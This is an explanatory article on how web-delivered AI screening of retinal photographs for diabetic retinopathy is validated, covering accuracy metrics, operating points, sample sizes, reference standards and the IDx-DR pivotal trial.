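# Validating web-delivered AI screening of retinal photographs before clinical or consumer use

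## What a retinal photograph shows and how software screens it

Automated retinal screening uses software to sort photographs of the back of the eye by whether the patient should see an eye specialist. The people screened usually have diabetes and no complaints about their sight. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy (DR), the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. Most of these programs run on a remote server, so a clinic needs a camera and an internet connection but no eye doctor on site. Running on a server also makes a program easy to offer to the public through a web page. Validation means finding out, before anyone relies on the results, how often they are right and for which people, cameras and images.

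### The retina and the camera

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its central part, the macula, provides the sharp vision used for reading. The optic nerve head, a pale disc to one side of the macula, is where the optic nerve leaves the eye for the brain. A fundus photograph is a colour picture of these structures and the blood vessels that branch out from the disc.

Taking a retinal photograph is difficult because light has to enter and leave through the pupil. StatPearls' *Fundus Camera* (2023), a medical reference article, describes the usual solution, in which a ring-shaped beam enters around the edge of the pupil and the camera records the light that returns through the middle. A small pupil leaves a bright crescent at the edge of the picture, eyelashes leave a haze, and a camera at the wrong distance loses detail. Cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens,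 is harder to work around. *Diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020), a World Health Organization (WHO) guide for health planners in Europe, names it as the main reason that photographic screening fails. Eye drops that widen (dilate) the pupil help, though they blur vision for hours. WHO estimates that 80–90% of people can do without them if the clinic has a camera built for undilated pupils.

### What diabetes does to the retina

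According to the US National Eye Institute's patient guide *Diabetic Retinopathy*, high blood sugar changes the tiny vessels that supply the retina. Some become blocked, and some leak fluid or bleed. New vessels then grow to make up for the blocked ones, but they are fragile and can bleed into the gel that fills the eye. Scar tissue can also pull the retina away from the wall behind it. Fluid that leaks into the macula causes swelling called diabetic macular oedema, which affects about 1 in 15 people with diabetes over time and can occur at any stage of retinopathy.

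Much of this is visible in a photograph. The earliest signs are microaneurysms, tiny red dots where a vessel wall bulges. Blots of blood, yellowish fatty deposits (hard exudates) and pale fluffy patches (cotton wool spots) come later. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes two further signs, veins with a beaded outline and abnormal small vessels within the retina, as the best predictors that new vessels will grow.

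Clinical trials grade these signs on a long scale from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), which most doctors find too complicated for daily use. Thirty specialists therefore met in 2002 and agreed on five grades. *Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales* (Wilkinson et al., 2003) contains these grades and a separate scale for macular oedema.

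| Grade | What an examiner finds | More than mild? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No abnormality | No |
| Mild | Microaneurysms only | No |
| Moderate | More than microaneurysms, less than severe | Yes |
| Severe | Any of: over 20 haemorrhages in every quarter of the retina; beaded veins in two quarters; prominent abnormal small vessels in one | Yes |
| Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding into the gel or in front of the retina | Yes |

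US-cleared software reduces the table to one question, whether the person has more than mild DR (mtmDR). Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, defined mtmDR as ETDRS level 35 or higher, macular oedema, or both, in at least one eye. The choice of threshold is a trade-off, as WHO points out, because a lower one can overload eye clinics with mild cases that need only monitoring, while a higher one risks finding advanced disease late.

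### Why anyone looks before there are symptoms

Early retinopathy usually causes no symptoms, and advanced retinopathy can cause sudden vision loss through bleeding or a detached retina. Laser treatment, injections and surgery can stop vision from getting worse, but the National Eye Institute warns that they will not undo existing damage. The disease is therefore best found before symptoms appear. In *Prevent and Slow the Progression of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), the American Diabetes Association recommends a first check at diagnosis for type 2 diabetes and within five years of onset for type 1, with at least yearly follow-up once any retinopathy appears. The association accepts photography for these checks, provided that people can promptly get a full eye examination when they need one.

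England has run a national DR screening programme since the early 2000s, and it screened 2.8 million people in 2018/2019, 83% of those eligible. Within about seven years of the programme's start, DR was no longer the most common cause of blindness among working-age adults there, as it had been for five decades. WHO calls this compelling evidence for systematic screening with timely treatment. But this is a before-and-after comparison, so better blood sugar control over the same years may explain part of the change.

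Few countries have anything similar. In the United States, fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes get the recommended eye checks, according to a 2026 overview in the trade journal Retinal Physician. Sending photographs to human graders elsewhere helps, but Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) note in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* that the reading can take days or weeks, and that many pictures turn out to be unusable long after the patient has gone home. Software can give a result, or show that a better picture is needed, while the patient is still there.

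### What a flat photograph misses

Macular oedema is a thickening of the retina, and a single fundus photograph does not record depth. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures thickness by reflecting infrared light off the retina to build a three-dimensional image of its layers. Graders who have only a photograph use an indirect sign. Under the scheme described in Cleland's *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, they count fatty deposits within one disc-width of the centre of the macula as macular oedema.

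The photographic stand-in misses many cases of macular swelling. In the trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, OCT found swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 people, and expert graders working from photographs identified only 6 of them. Those graders had paired images, which give some impression of depth that a clinic's flat pictures lack. The software flagged 16 of the 19, but it was reporting mtmDR of any kind, so other damage in the same eyes could have triggered it. The result therefore doesn't prove that software can detect thickness in a flat image.

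A standard photograph also covers only the central 45 to 50 degrees or so of the retina, so damage further out does not appear. A clear result applies only to DR. In the same trial, 11 people had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve head, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged 5 of them.

### One patient's images, from camera to result

That trial tested IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which in 2018 became the first autonomous AI screening system authorised in the US. Autonomous means that the clinic acts on the result without a clinician reading the image.

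A staff member photographs each eye twice with a specific table-top camera, the Topcon NW400, centring one picture on the macula and the other on the optic nerve head. The operators in the trial had no experience photographing eyes and received four hours of training. Other programs need fewer pictures. AEYE-DS, which Dvey-Aharon and colleagues tested, needs one per eye.

**Upload.** Software on the clinic's computer sends the four images over a secure connection to the maker's server. Each image must be at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a reprint of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision summary. The FDA's warnings also rule out scanned images, poor-quality images and any not taken with a digital fundus camera.

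Before looking for disease, a separate algorithm checks that the photograph shows the right area of retina and that focus, colour balance and exposure are adequate. If the photograph fails, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is framing or image quality, and tries again. After three failures, the operator dilates the pupils and has three more attempts. About 65% of the trial's participants passed on the first set of pictures, and about 24% needed dilation.

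The images that pass go to the classifier. IDx-DR uses a set of detectors, each trained to find one type of damage, such as haemorrhages or fatty deposits. Most are convolutional neural networks, programs that learn visual patterns from labelled examples, and were trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one judgement about the patient. Broadly, a classifier of this sort produces a number that rises with the apparent likelihood of disease.

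A nurse needs more than a number to decide what to do, so the maker sets a cut-off, called the **operating point**, above which the software reports disease. IDx fixed its cut-off and locked the whole program before the trial began. This prevented the company from looking at the results and then choosing a cut-off that happened to suit those patients.

The software returns one of three results. Two are recommendations to the clinic, either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months (Lee, 2018, reporting the authorisation for the American Academy of Ophthalmology). The third is that the images are ungradable, meaning too poor to read reliably, so the patient gets no answer about disease. The FDA's instruction in that case is to retest at once or refer, because an eye that can't be photographed clearly even after dilation may have a cataract or retinopathy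 that already threatens sight.

Some services use software for only part of the grading. Scotland's screening programme uses an automated grader to identify the roughly 40% of patients at lowest risk, and human graders read the other patients' photographs.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers judge such a program by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available judgement of who has the disease. Suppose 100 people with diabetes come for screening, all with readable images, and 20 of them have mtmDR.

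| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: refer | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Software: rescreen later | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the software flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software clears, here 72 of 80, also 90%. The 2 people with the disease whom the software clears are false negatives.

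A patient who gets a result wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "refer" results that are correct, here 18 of 26, or 69%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of clear results that are correct, here 72 of 74, or 97%. Both depend on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 100 people had the disease and the software kept its 90% sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 9 of them and 9 healthy people. The PPV would fall to 50% and the NPV would rise to 99%.

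Real trials show the same effect. IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198 people with mtmDR and cleared 556 of 621 without it, giving a PPV of 73% and an NPV of 96%. Nearly a quarter of those participants had mtmDR, partly because the investigators had sought out people with poorly controlled diabetes. In the first AEYE-DS trial, 12.3% of participants had it. AEYE-DS had higher sensitivity (93%) and slightly higher specificity (91%) than IDx-DR, but its PPV was only 60%, with an NPV of 99%.

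Moving the operating point reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a lower cut-off, the imaginary program might catch 19 of the 20 instead of 18, but send 16 healthy people to a specialist instead of 8. Changing the cut-off doesn't help people whose images were ungradable. The table omits them, and a study that leaves them out can still report excellent percentages.

### Three routes to the software

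People can reach screening software over the web in three ways, and the evidence for each is very different.

In a **clinic service**, such as IDx-DR, staff photograph a patient with a camera specified by the software's maker and send the images to a cloud server. The patient has a diabetes diagnosis, staff can retake a bad picture, and a clinician receives the result. In the United States such software is available only on prescription. The choice of camera matters. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2024) paired an updated version of the software with a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image per eye with less contrast and less of the retina in view. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who tested a rival product, report that system's sensitivity as 81% and its specificity as 82%.

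An **open upload page** accepts an image file from anyone. The file might be a hospital photograph, a phone snapshot of a printout or a picture of something other than a retina. The person uploading it may not have diabetes, or may already have symptoms that need an urgent appointment regardless of the software's result.

A **general-purpose chatbot**, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, will comment on almost any image a user gives it. It replies in free text and has no published operating point for retinopathy, and the wording of the question can change the answer.

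A trial of a clinic service measures how one program performs with a particular camera, imaging routine, definition of disease and group of patients. Performance depends on all of these, according to *From validation to public health impact*, a review of the field (Chen and Chen, 2026). An open upload page can change the camera, the routine and the patients even when the program stays the same, and a chatbot also replaces the program, so the clinic's figures can't be applied to either.

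## How much sensitivity and specificity a screening tool needs

A trial's sensitivity and specificity figures apply only to the clinic service where it was run. Even there, a tool with 87% sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 people with the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed case does, how many unnecessary referrals eye clinics can handle, and what care patients would get without the software.

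### Choosing the operating point

A developer can place the cut-off anywhere in the classifier's range of scores. Plotting the sensitivity at every cut-off against the false-positive rate (100% minus the specificity) gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 1.0 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Because this area covers every possible cut-off, it does not give the sensitivity and specificity at the single cut-off a clinic uses.

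*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) sets out the thinking of the UK National Screening Committee, which advises British governments on screening. Macdonald and colleagues argue that decisions about adopting software should rest on its accuracy at the chosen cut-off. They treat the choice of cut-off as a clinical one, because a missed case and a false alarm rarely do equal harm.

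The AEYE-DS trial gives an idea of the exchange rate. The company analysed the same group of people with one image per eye and again with two, and Innolitics reprints the results in its copy of the FDA clearance documents. Adding an image is not the same as moving the cut-off, but it had a similar effect. With two images the software found 54 of the 57 people with mtmDR instead of 53, and wrongly flagged 46 of the 405 people without it instead of 35. That is 11 more false alarms for one more case. The general rule is:

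extra false alarms per extra case = (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × (rise in false-positive rate ÷ rise in sensitivity)

Here the false-positive rate rose by 2.7 percentage points and the sensitivity by 1.8, a ratio of about 1.55. If those rates held elsewhere, each extra case detected would bring about 5 more false alarms where 24% of people have the disease and about 29 where 5% have it. The rise in sensitivity came from a single patient, so the numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. Still, a cut-off that makes sense in a high-risk diabetes clinic can be wasteful in a low-risk population.

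The specificity a tool needs also depends on who sees the people it flags. In the American model, they go straight to an eye care professional. British programmes can tolerate far more false alarms because they have human graders, who can overrule one in a few minutes. *Target Product Profile for a Machine Learning–Automated Retinal Imaging Analysis Software* (Macdonald, Dinnes and colleagues, 2024) reports 90.5% sensitivity and 67.4% specificity for Scotland's automated grader. For EyeArt, a US-cleared program made by Eyenuk, it reports 95.7% and 54% on English screening images. Both pairs of figures count ungradable images as ones the software should flag. A specificity of 54% would be unworkable in a clinic without graders. Among 10,000 patients, 500 of them with the disease, it would send 4,370 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

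Human graders don't catch every false positive. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues warn of anchoring, where a grader who knows that the software flagged an image becomes more inclined to agree. Small losses of specificity also add up in a national programme. About 12% of people screened in England have referable disease, according to Retinal Physician. At that rate, if every positive result led directly to a hospital appointment, losing one percentage point of specificity would add about 8,800 unnecessary appointments for every million people screened. The longer queues would delay treatment for people who have the disease.

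### Who set the goals, and why

The FDA's rule for this class of software sets no minimum accuracy. It requires makers to report sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive values with confidence intervals, and leaves performance goals to be set for each product.

The thresholds for IDx-DR were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The FDA's decision summary, as reprinted by Innolitics, says they reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". They therefore depended partly on how many people the company expected to recruit, and the summary does not derive either number from the harm that a missed case or a false alarm would do.

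Elsewhere in the summary, where it weighs benefits against risks, the agency regards false negatives as the main danger because they delay treatment. It argues that DR usually progresses slowly, that repeat screening gives further chances to find it, and that some of the people missed will have a regular eye examination anyway. A false positive leads to an examination that the patient should be having every year in any case. This reasoning holds only if patients come back for repeat screening or eye examinations.

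According to its clearance summary, AEYE-DS had predefined performance goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. The summary gives no reason for either.

The older British benchmark of 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity dates from a 1995 British Diabetic Association meeting in Exeter, according to Scanlon (2017), in *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016*. Scanlon, who helped to build the programme, describes the figures as the consensus of the clinicians present and gives no calculation behind them. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, has used the same figures and added a 5% standard for technical failures, according to Primary Care Notebook's *Screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

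Programmes have found the specificity target harder to reach than the sensitivity target. Scanlon writes that most studies of photographic screening exceed 85% sensitivity, but that 95% specificity is difficult to reach if unreadable images count as positive. In the study of 1,549 people that led England to dilate everyone's pupils, two photographs per eye through dilated pupils gave 87.8% sensitivity and 86.1% specificity. A single photograph through an undilated pupil gave 86.0% sensitivity and 76.7% specificity.

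| Benchmark | Sensitivity | Specificity | Who set it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British clinicians, 1995 | 80% | 95% | Meeting of the British Diabetic Association | Consensus |
| English graders, current | Above 85% | None cited | National screening programme | None cited |
| IDx-DR trial | 85% | 82.5% | Company, in discussion with the FDA | Expected enrolment and regulatory requirements |
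| AEYE-DS trial | 82% | 87% | Predefined in the company's trial | None stated |

The English standard applies to human graders and defines "referable" differently. England had to decide how much risk of developing proliferative retinopathy to accept in people it would not see again for a year. Based on ETDRS data, the options were 6.2% and 11.3%, and England chose 11.3%. Scanlon considers the international referral threshold, anything more than mild disease, too early for the programme. So an English grader and American software with 85% sensitivity are detecting different groups of patients, and the English group has more severe retinopathy on average.

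### The same software in two populations

After a statistical correction for how the trial recruited participants, IDx-DR's published sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%. The table applies these figures to two groups of 10,000 people, one in which 24% have mtmDR, as in the trial, and one in which 5% do.

| | 24% have mtmDR | 5% have mtmDR |
|---|---|---|
| People with mtmDR | 2,400 | 500 |
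| Found | 2,093 | 436 |
| Missed | 307 | 64 |
| Healthy people flagged | 707 | 884 |
| Healthy people cleared | 6,893 | 8,616 |
| PPV | 75% | 33% |
| NPV | 96% | 99% |

In the low-risk group, two out of three referrals are false alarms. The NPV rises from 96% to 99% only because fewer people in this group have the disease. The software still misses 12.8% of those who do.

A high NPV is therefore easy to get among low-risk people. If only 1% of users have mtmDR, a program that cleared everyone without looking at the images would have an NPV of 99% but would detect no cases. A program that missed half of all cases and kept the 90.7% specificity would have an NPV of 99.4%. The makers of either program could truthfully advertise that "99% of clear results are correct."

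An NPV is more informative when compared with the person's risk before the test. A clear result lowers the chance of disease from 5% to 0.7% in the 5% group, and from 24% to 4.3% in the 24% group. The odds of disease fall about sevenfold in both groups because the size of the fall depends only on sensitivity and specificity ((1 − 0.872) ÷ 0.907 is about 0.14).

### Why the lower bound has to clear the goal

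A trial tests a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different estimate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

Suppose the goal is a sensitivity above 85% and a program's true sensitivity is exactly 85%. If passing required only a measured sensitivity above 85%, this inadequate program would pass about half of all trials by chance. Requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 85% cuts that risk to 2.5%.

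In the AEYE-DS trial, the software found 53 of 57 people with mtmDR, or 93.0%, with an interval from 83.3% to 97.2%. The lower bound narrowly passed the 82% goal. Had the software missed five people instead of four, the same method would have put the lower bound at 81.1%, and the trial would have failed. Specificity with two images per eye did fail, because its lower bound was 85.2% and the goal was 87%. The company argued that this shortfall posed no risk because it meant only extra referrals, and the instructions for use allow either one or two images per eye.

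The IDx-DR trial formally tested whether the software's sensitivity was above 75% and its specificity above 77.5%. The measured sensitivity was 87.2%, with a lower confidence bound of 81.8%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%. The abstract by Abràmoff and colleagues nevertheless presents the result as exceeding an endpoint of 85%. The statisticians had assumed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity when they calculated how many people to recruit. The lower bound for specificity was 88.3%, which is above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

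AEYE-DS had to beat a higher statistical floor than IDx-DR (82% versus 75%), even though its 82% looks more lenient than IDx-DR's 85%. Anyone quoting a performance goal should say whether the lower confidence bound or only the point estimate had to exceed it.

### How many people a trial needs

The narrower the gap between a program's true accuracy and its goal, the more people a trial needs to tell them apart. For a single proportion, such as sensitivity, the usual formula is:

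n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here n is the number of people with the disease, p₀ is the sensitivity goal and p₁ is what the developer believes the program's true sensitivity to be. The 1.96 corresponds to a 2.5% risk of passing a program whose true sensitivity only equals the goal. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of passing a program whose true sensitivity is p₁.

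If the goal is 85% and the true sensitivity is 92%, the first term is 1.96 × 0.357, or 0.700, and the second is 0.84 × 0.271, or 0.228. Their sum squared is 0.8615, and dividing by 0.07² (0.0049) gives 175.8, so the trial needs 176 people with the disease. Under the test that the formula assumes, the software would pass if it missed 17 of them but fail if it missed 18.

A trial that needs 176 people with the disease must recruit many more, because nobody knows in advance who has it. At 5% prevalence, it must recruit about 3,520 people, plus extra to replace those whose images turn out to be unreadable.

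| True sensitivity | Cases needed to show more than 85% | People to recruit at 24% prevalence | People to recruit at 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 79 | 330 | 1,580 |
| 92% | 176 | 733 | 3,520 |
| 90% | 363 | 1,513 | 7,260 |
| 87.2% | 1,989 | 8,288 | 39,780 |

The last row shows why IDx-DR's trial, with 198 cases, could not have established a sensitivity above 85%. Its designers set a floor of 75% and expected a sensitivity of 85%. With 85% power, the formula gives 149 cases, the number they planned for.

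Recruiting higher-risk people makes it quicker to find enough cases. About half of the cases in the IDx-DR trial (101 of 198) came from a phase that sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues accept such enrichment for studying rare or difficult cases, but they warn that it makes specificity and cost-effectiveness hard to judge, because the participants no longer resemble the people the service will screen. IDx-DR's statisticians corrected the specificity for this enrichment.

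### Two eyes of one person

Counting both eyes of each person adds less information to a study than doubling the number of people, because a person's two eyes have had the same blood sugar for the same number of years. Both eyes often have a small pupil or a cataract, and the same operator photographs them. If the software misses disease in one eye, it is more likely to miss it in the other.

Statisticians account for the correlation between a person's two eyes, r, by dividing the number of eyes by 1 + r. If r is 0.6, then 200 eyes from 100 people carry as much information as 125 unrelated eyes. Ignoring the correlation makes the confidence interval too narrow, so its lower bound may meet the sensitivity or specificity goal when the correct lower bound would not.

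*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Lim, Regillo and colleagues, 2022) compared EyeArt with eye doctors on 999 eyes from 521 people. The doctors' estimated sensitivity was 27.7%, with an interval of 20.1% to 35.2% after adjusting for pairs of eyes from the same person. Treating the 207 diseased eyes as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 22% to 34%. The FDA's rule bars makers from assuming that several samples from one patient are independent unless they can justify it. The evaluations of IDx-DR and AEYE-DS avoided this problem by comparing one result per person with the grade of the worse eye.

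### What the software should be compared with

The reference standard, which establishes who has the disease, is often confused with the comparator, which is the care that the software would replace. The comparator determines how good the software has to be. Researchers disagree about both the reference standard and the comparator.

IDx-DR's trial compared the software with a near-perfect reference standard. Specialist readers at a reading centre graded wide-angle paired photographs and OCT scans, which contain far more information than the software received, making high sensitivity harder to reach. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in an earlier laboratory study, in which experts graded the same flat images that the software analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the fall to 87% partly to the stricter standard, and also to the better pictures taken by professional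 photographers and a less selective group of patients.

Doctors do worse still against that standard. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three older studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, EyeArt detected about 96% of eyes with mtmDR, retina specialists 59.5% and general ophthalmologists 20.6%. On these figures, requiring near-perfect sensitivity would mean rejecting software that finds far more disease than an ophthalmologist's examination does.

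The EyeArt study's comparison of the software with doctors needs some care, partly because three of its seven authors worked for EyeArt's maker. The doctors cleared more than 98% of healthy eyes, while the software cleared 86–88%. Of the 196 diseased eyes that EyeArt could grade, 122 had moderate retinopathy without macular oedema, which calls for closer follow-up but not immediate evaluation. A doctor who overlooks a few small haemorrhages in such an eye has missed more-than-mild diabetic retinopathy by the reading centre's definition, but finding them may not have changed the patient's treatment that day. But at least 54 of the other eyes had macular oedema, which does need immediate evaluation, and the doctors' overall sensitivity does not show how many of those they missed.

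The UK committee prefers a different comparator. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues say it should be the standard of care, meaning the programme's own human graders working under normal conditions. Graders in a laboratory study may behave differently because they know they are in one, and they may be more or less skilled than those in the service. Macdonald and colleagues accept the final grade from a multi-layered grading system like England's as the reference standard, because wider photography or specialist arbitration may be impractical in very large studies and may not predict true disease any better.

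The weakness of this approach is that the graders see only what the camera recorded. In a study that Scanlon describes, two dilated photographs per eye had a sensitivity of 80.2% against the full set of seven paired photographs. Software that agreed perfectly with graders of the two photographs could therefore miss about a fifth of the disease. If software found disease that the graders had overlooked, a validation study would record it as a false positive.

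For people who would otherwise have no eye check, the software should be compared with no screening. Multiplying uptake by sensitivity gives the share of all disease that a service finds. Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye care provider. At those rates, a specialist who missed nothing would find 22% of the disease, and software with 87.2% sensitivity would find 87%. The trial took place in a clinic, and the gap may be smaller for older patients who already have an eye doctor.

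Comparing a tool only with no screening sets almost no standard, because any test that finds one case does better. The comparison also leaves out the harm of false reassurance. Someone who would have gone to an eye doctor but stays at home because of a clear result may be worse off if the software is less accurate than the doctor's exam. A claim that software is better than nothing needs evidence that its users would otherwise have gone unscreened.

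The most informative study design tests the software and the current graders on the same patients and scores both against one reference standard. The results show how much disease each misses, so the screening service can judge whether a difference in accuracy is worth the change in how many people it can screen.

### Vision-threatening disease needs its own figure

Two programs with the same sensitivity for mtmDR can differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose 50 of the 500 people with mtmDR in the low-risk group have vision-threatening DR, meaning severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema. Each program misses 64 of the 500, so both have 87.2% sensitivity for mtmDR. If the first program misses 2 of the people with vision-threatening DR and the second misses 20, their sensitivities for vision-threatening DR are 96% and 60%.

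Mistaking a healthy eye for one with slight changes rarely matters, but grading an eye with sight-threatening disease as healthy can lead to the patient losing their vision. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues therefore ask for a full table of software grades against true grades, with confidence intervals. However, England's quality standard sets no separate sensitivity for proliferative disease.

The available figures show why it is useful to report sensitivity for vision-threatening disease separately. IDx-DR missed 25 people with mtmDR, only one of whom had vision-threatening disease as judged from photographs. Its sensitivity for vision-threatening disease was 37 of 38, or 97%, with a confidence interval from 86% to nearly 100%. Including macular oedema that only OCT revealed, sensitivity was 47 of 51, or 92%. In an American comparison of seven programs that Retinal Physician describes,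 one program found only 74% of proliferative cases.

Bair (2026) argues in a letter, *Targeting vision-threatening disease in EyeArt-based diabetic retinopathy screening*, that preventing blindness is the main reason to screen, so vision-threatening retinopathy should be the primary endpoint and developers should set the cut-off for it. A service could then accept missing more cases of mild disease in exchange for fewer referrals, which would help where specialists are scarce. But it could also miss more people with moderate retinopathy, whom the American Academy of Ophthalmology wants followed more often than once a year. Such a cut-off is safer where patients reliably return for rescreening.

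Whatever its primary endpoint, a validation report should state the sensitivity for vision-threatening DR separately, with the number of cases, the confidence interval and the method used to detect macular oedema. Collecting enough cases is difficult. Retinal Physician describes a study of about 200,000 London screening visits, roughly 1% of which involved proliferative disease. At that rate, finding the 176 cases needed to show more than 85% sensitivity would require screening about 17,600 people. Showing more than 95% when the true figure is 98% would take about 330 cases, or 33,000 people. Few companies will recruit that many patients for a trial, so the evidence on proliferative disease will have to come largely from stored images that screening programmes have already graded.

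## Reference standards and pivotal trials

Testing a program on images that a screening service has already graded means scoring it against the graders' opinions. If a grader overlooked a haemorrhage, a program that finds it is marked wrong. Companies that want clearance pay for better grading than a screening service can afford. They use it in a pivotal trial, the main study that a regulator relies on when deciding whether to allow a product onto the market.

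### Who decides that disease is present

The cheapest reference standard is one clinician who examines the eye or reads the photograph, but this is a poor standard for retinopathy. In studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists looking directly into the eye found as few as a third of cases. A trial that used their diagnoses as the reference standard would have recorded many diseased patients as healthy.

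A panel of graders corrects some individual errors. If three graders each get 10% of images wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%. Real panels gain less because faint lesions and blurred patches are hard for every grader. Under majority voting, two graders who overlook a lesion outvote the one who saw it. With adjudication, a senior grader reviews the disputed image and can side with either view. EyeArt's trial used adjudication. A more experienced grader regraded the eye if two independent graders differed by more than a preset margin, according to the FDA document that Innolitics reprints.

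The strongest standard in use for DR also gives the panel better images. The graders work at an independent reading centre, a laboratory that grades images for clinical trials. The IDx-DR trial used the University of Wisconsin's reading centre. A photographer certified by the centre dilated each patient's pupils and took four pairs of overlapping photographs per eye, covering more than twice the area of retina that the software analysed. The same photographer made an OCT scan of the macula. Three graders read the photographs and decided by majority vote, without knowing the software's result or the OCT findings.

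Even a reading centre has to choose what counts as disease, and that choice can change the software's measured sensitivity. In the IDx-DR trial, 29 people had macular oedema on photographs and 19 had it on OCT, but only 6 had it on both. The 29 had an average central thickness of 239 micrometres, well below the 300 that counted as swelling on OCT. The two methods disagreed partly because the photographic definition includes thickening or fatty deposits near the centre of the macula as well as at it. Counting the OCT cases as disease lowered the software's sensitivity from 87.2% to 85.9%. In one of the AEYE-DS trials, the same change lowered it from 93% to 90%.

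### How a weak reference changes the score

Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes have their eyes photographed, and 200 of them have mtmDR. A program flags 180 of the 200 and clears 720 of the 800 without mtmDR, so its true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. The table shows how the program would score on the same people against four reference standards.

| Reference standard | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
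|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 90% | 90% |
| Misses 80 cases, unrelated to the software's misses | 90% | 83% |
| Misses 80 cases, including all 20 that the software misses | 100% | 84% |
| Labels 40 healthy people as diseased | 77% | 90% |

When the reference misses cases that the software correctly detects, those detections count as false alarms and lower the software's apparent specificity. When both miss the same cases, the study doesn't count the software's errors, and its sensitivity looks perfect. A much worse program that found only the 120 cases the reference found would score 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity, and would look better than the program that found 180.

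False labels of disease, by contrast, reduce the apparent sensitivity. The software correctly clears most of the mislabelled people, but each one it clears counts as a missed case. The effect grows as the disease gets rarer. If 50 of the 1,000 people had the disease instead of 200, the same 40 wrong labels would reduce the apparent sensitivity to about 54%.

### When the software and its judges see the same picture

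In many studies of stored images, experts grade only the photographs that the software receives. These photographs can't show a lesion outside the frame or behind a cataract, or macular swelling that has left no fatty deposits. The study therefore records eyes with only these problems as healthy, and counts the software as correct when it clears them.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the laboratory version of IDx-DR reached 97% sensitivity and an area under the ROC curve of 0.980, which was statistically indistinguishable from that of a program that always gave the right answer. This was possible because the experts who supplied the answers disagreed with one another. Once software agrees with graders about as well as they agree among themselves, their grades cannot show whether a newer version is any better.

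Same-image grading is a good test of whether software reads a photograph as a specialist would. That may be enough for a service whose human graders already work from the same photographs. It is a weak basis for an autonomous product, because a patient the software clears may not have another eye check for a year. Studies that use it should report their results as agreement with graders, not as detection of disease.

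### The IDx-DR trial step by step

Between January and July 2017, ten primary-care practices across the United States enrolled 900 people with diabetes who were at least 22 years old, had no symptoms and had never been diagnosed with retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director, employee and shareholder of the company. A contract research organisation managed the data and audited the sites.

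The practices' own staff, all new to eye photography, took the photographs for the software with no training beyond the four-hour course. According to Innolitics' copy of the FDA decision summary, trainees first had to document that they had each successfully photographed ten people.

At each visit, the software showed the operator whether the images were good enough but sent the disease result straight to the contract research organisation. Later in the visit, the certified photographer took the reference images with a different camera.

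A statistician who could not see any results followed a procedure in the protocol to decide when the trial should start seeking out people with high blood sugar. This phase supplied 319 participants.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Enrolled | 900 |
| Completed all procedures | 892 |
| Had a reading-centre grade | 852 |
| Also had a disease result from the software | 819 |

Of the 819 people, 198 had mtmDR and 621 did not. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), and specificity, corrected for the recruitment of high-risk people, was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Imageability, the share of people with a reading-centre grade for whom the software could give a result, was 96.1% (819 of 852). Of everyone who completed the procedures, 92% could be analysed.

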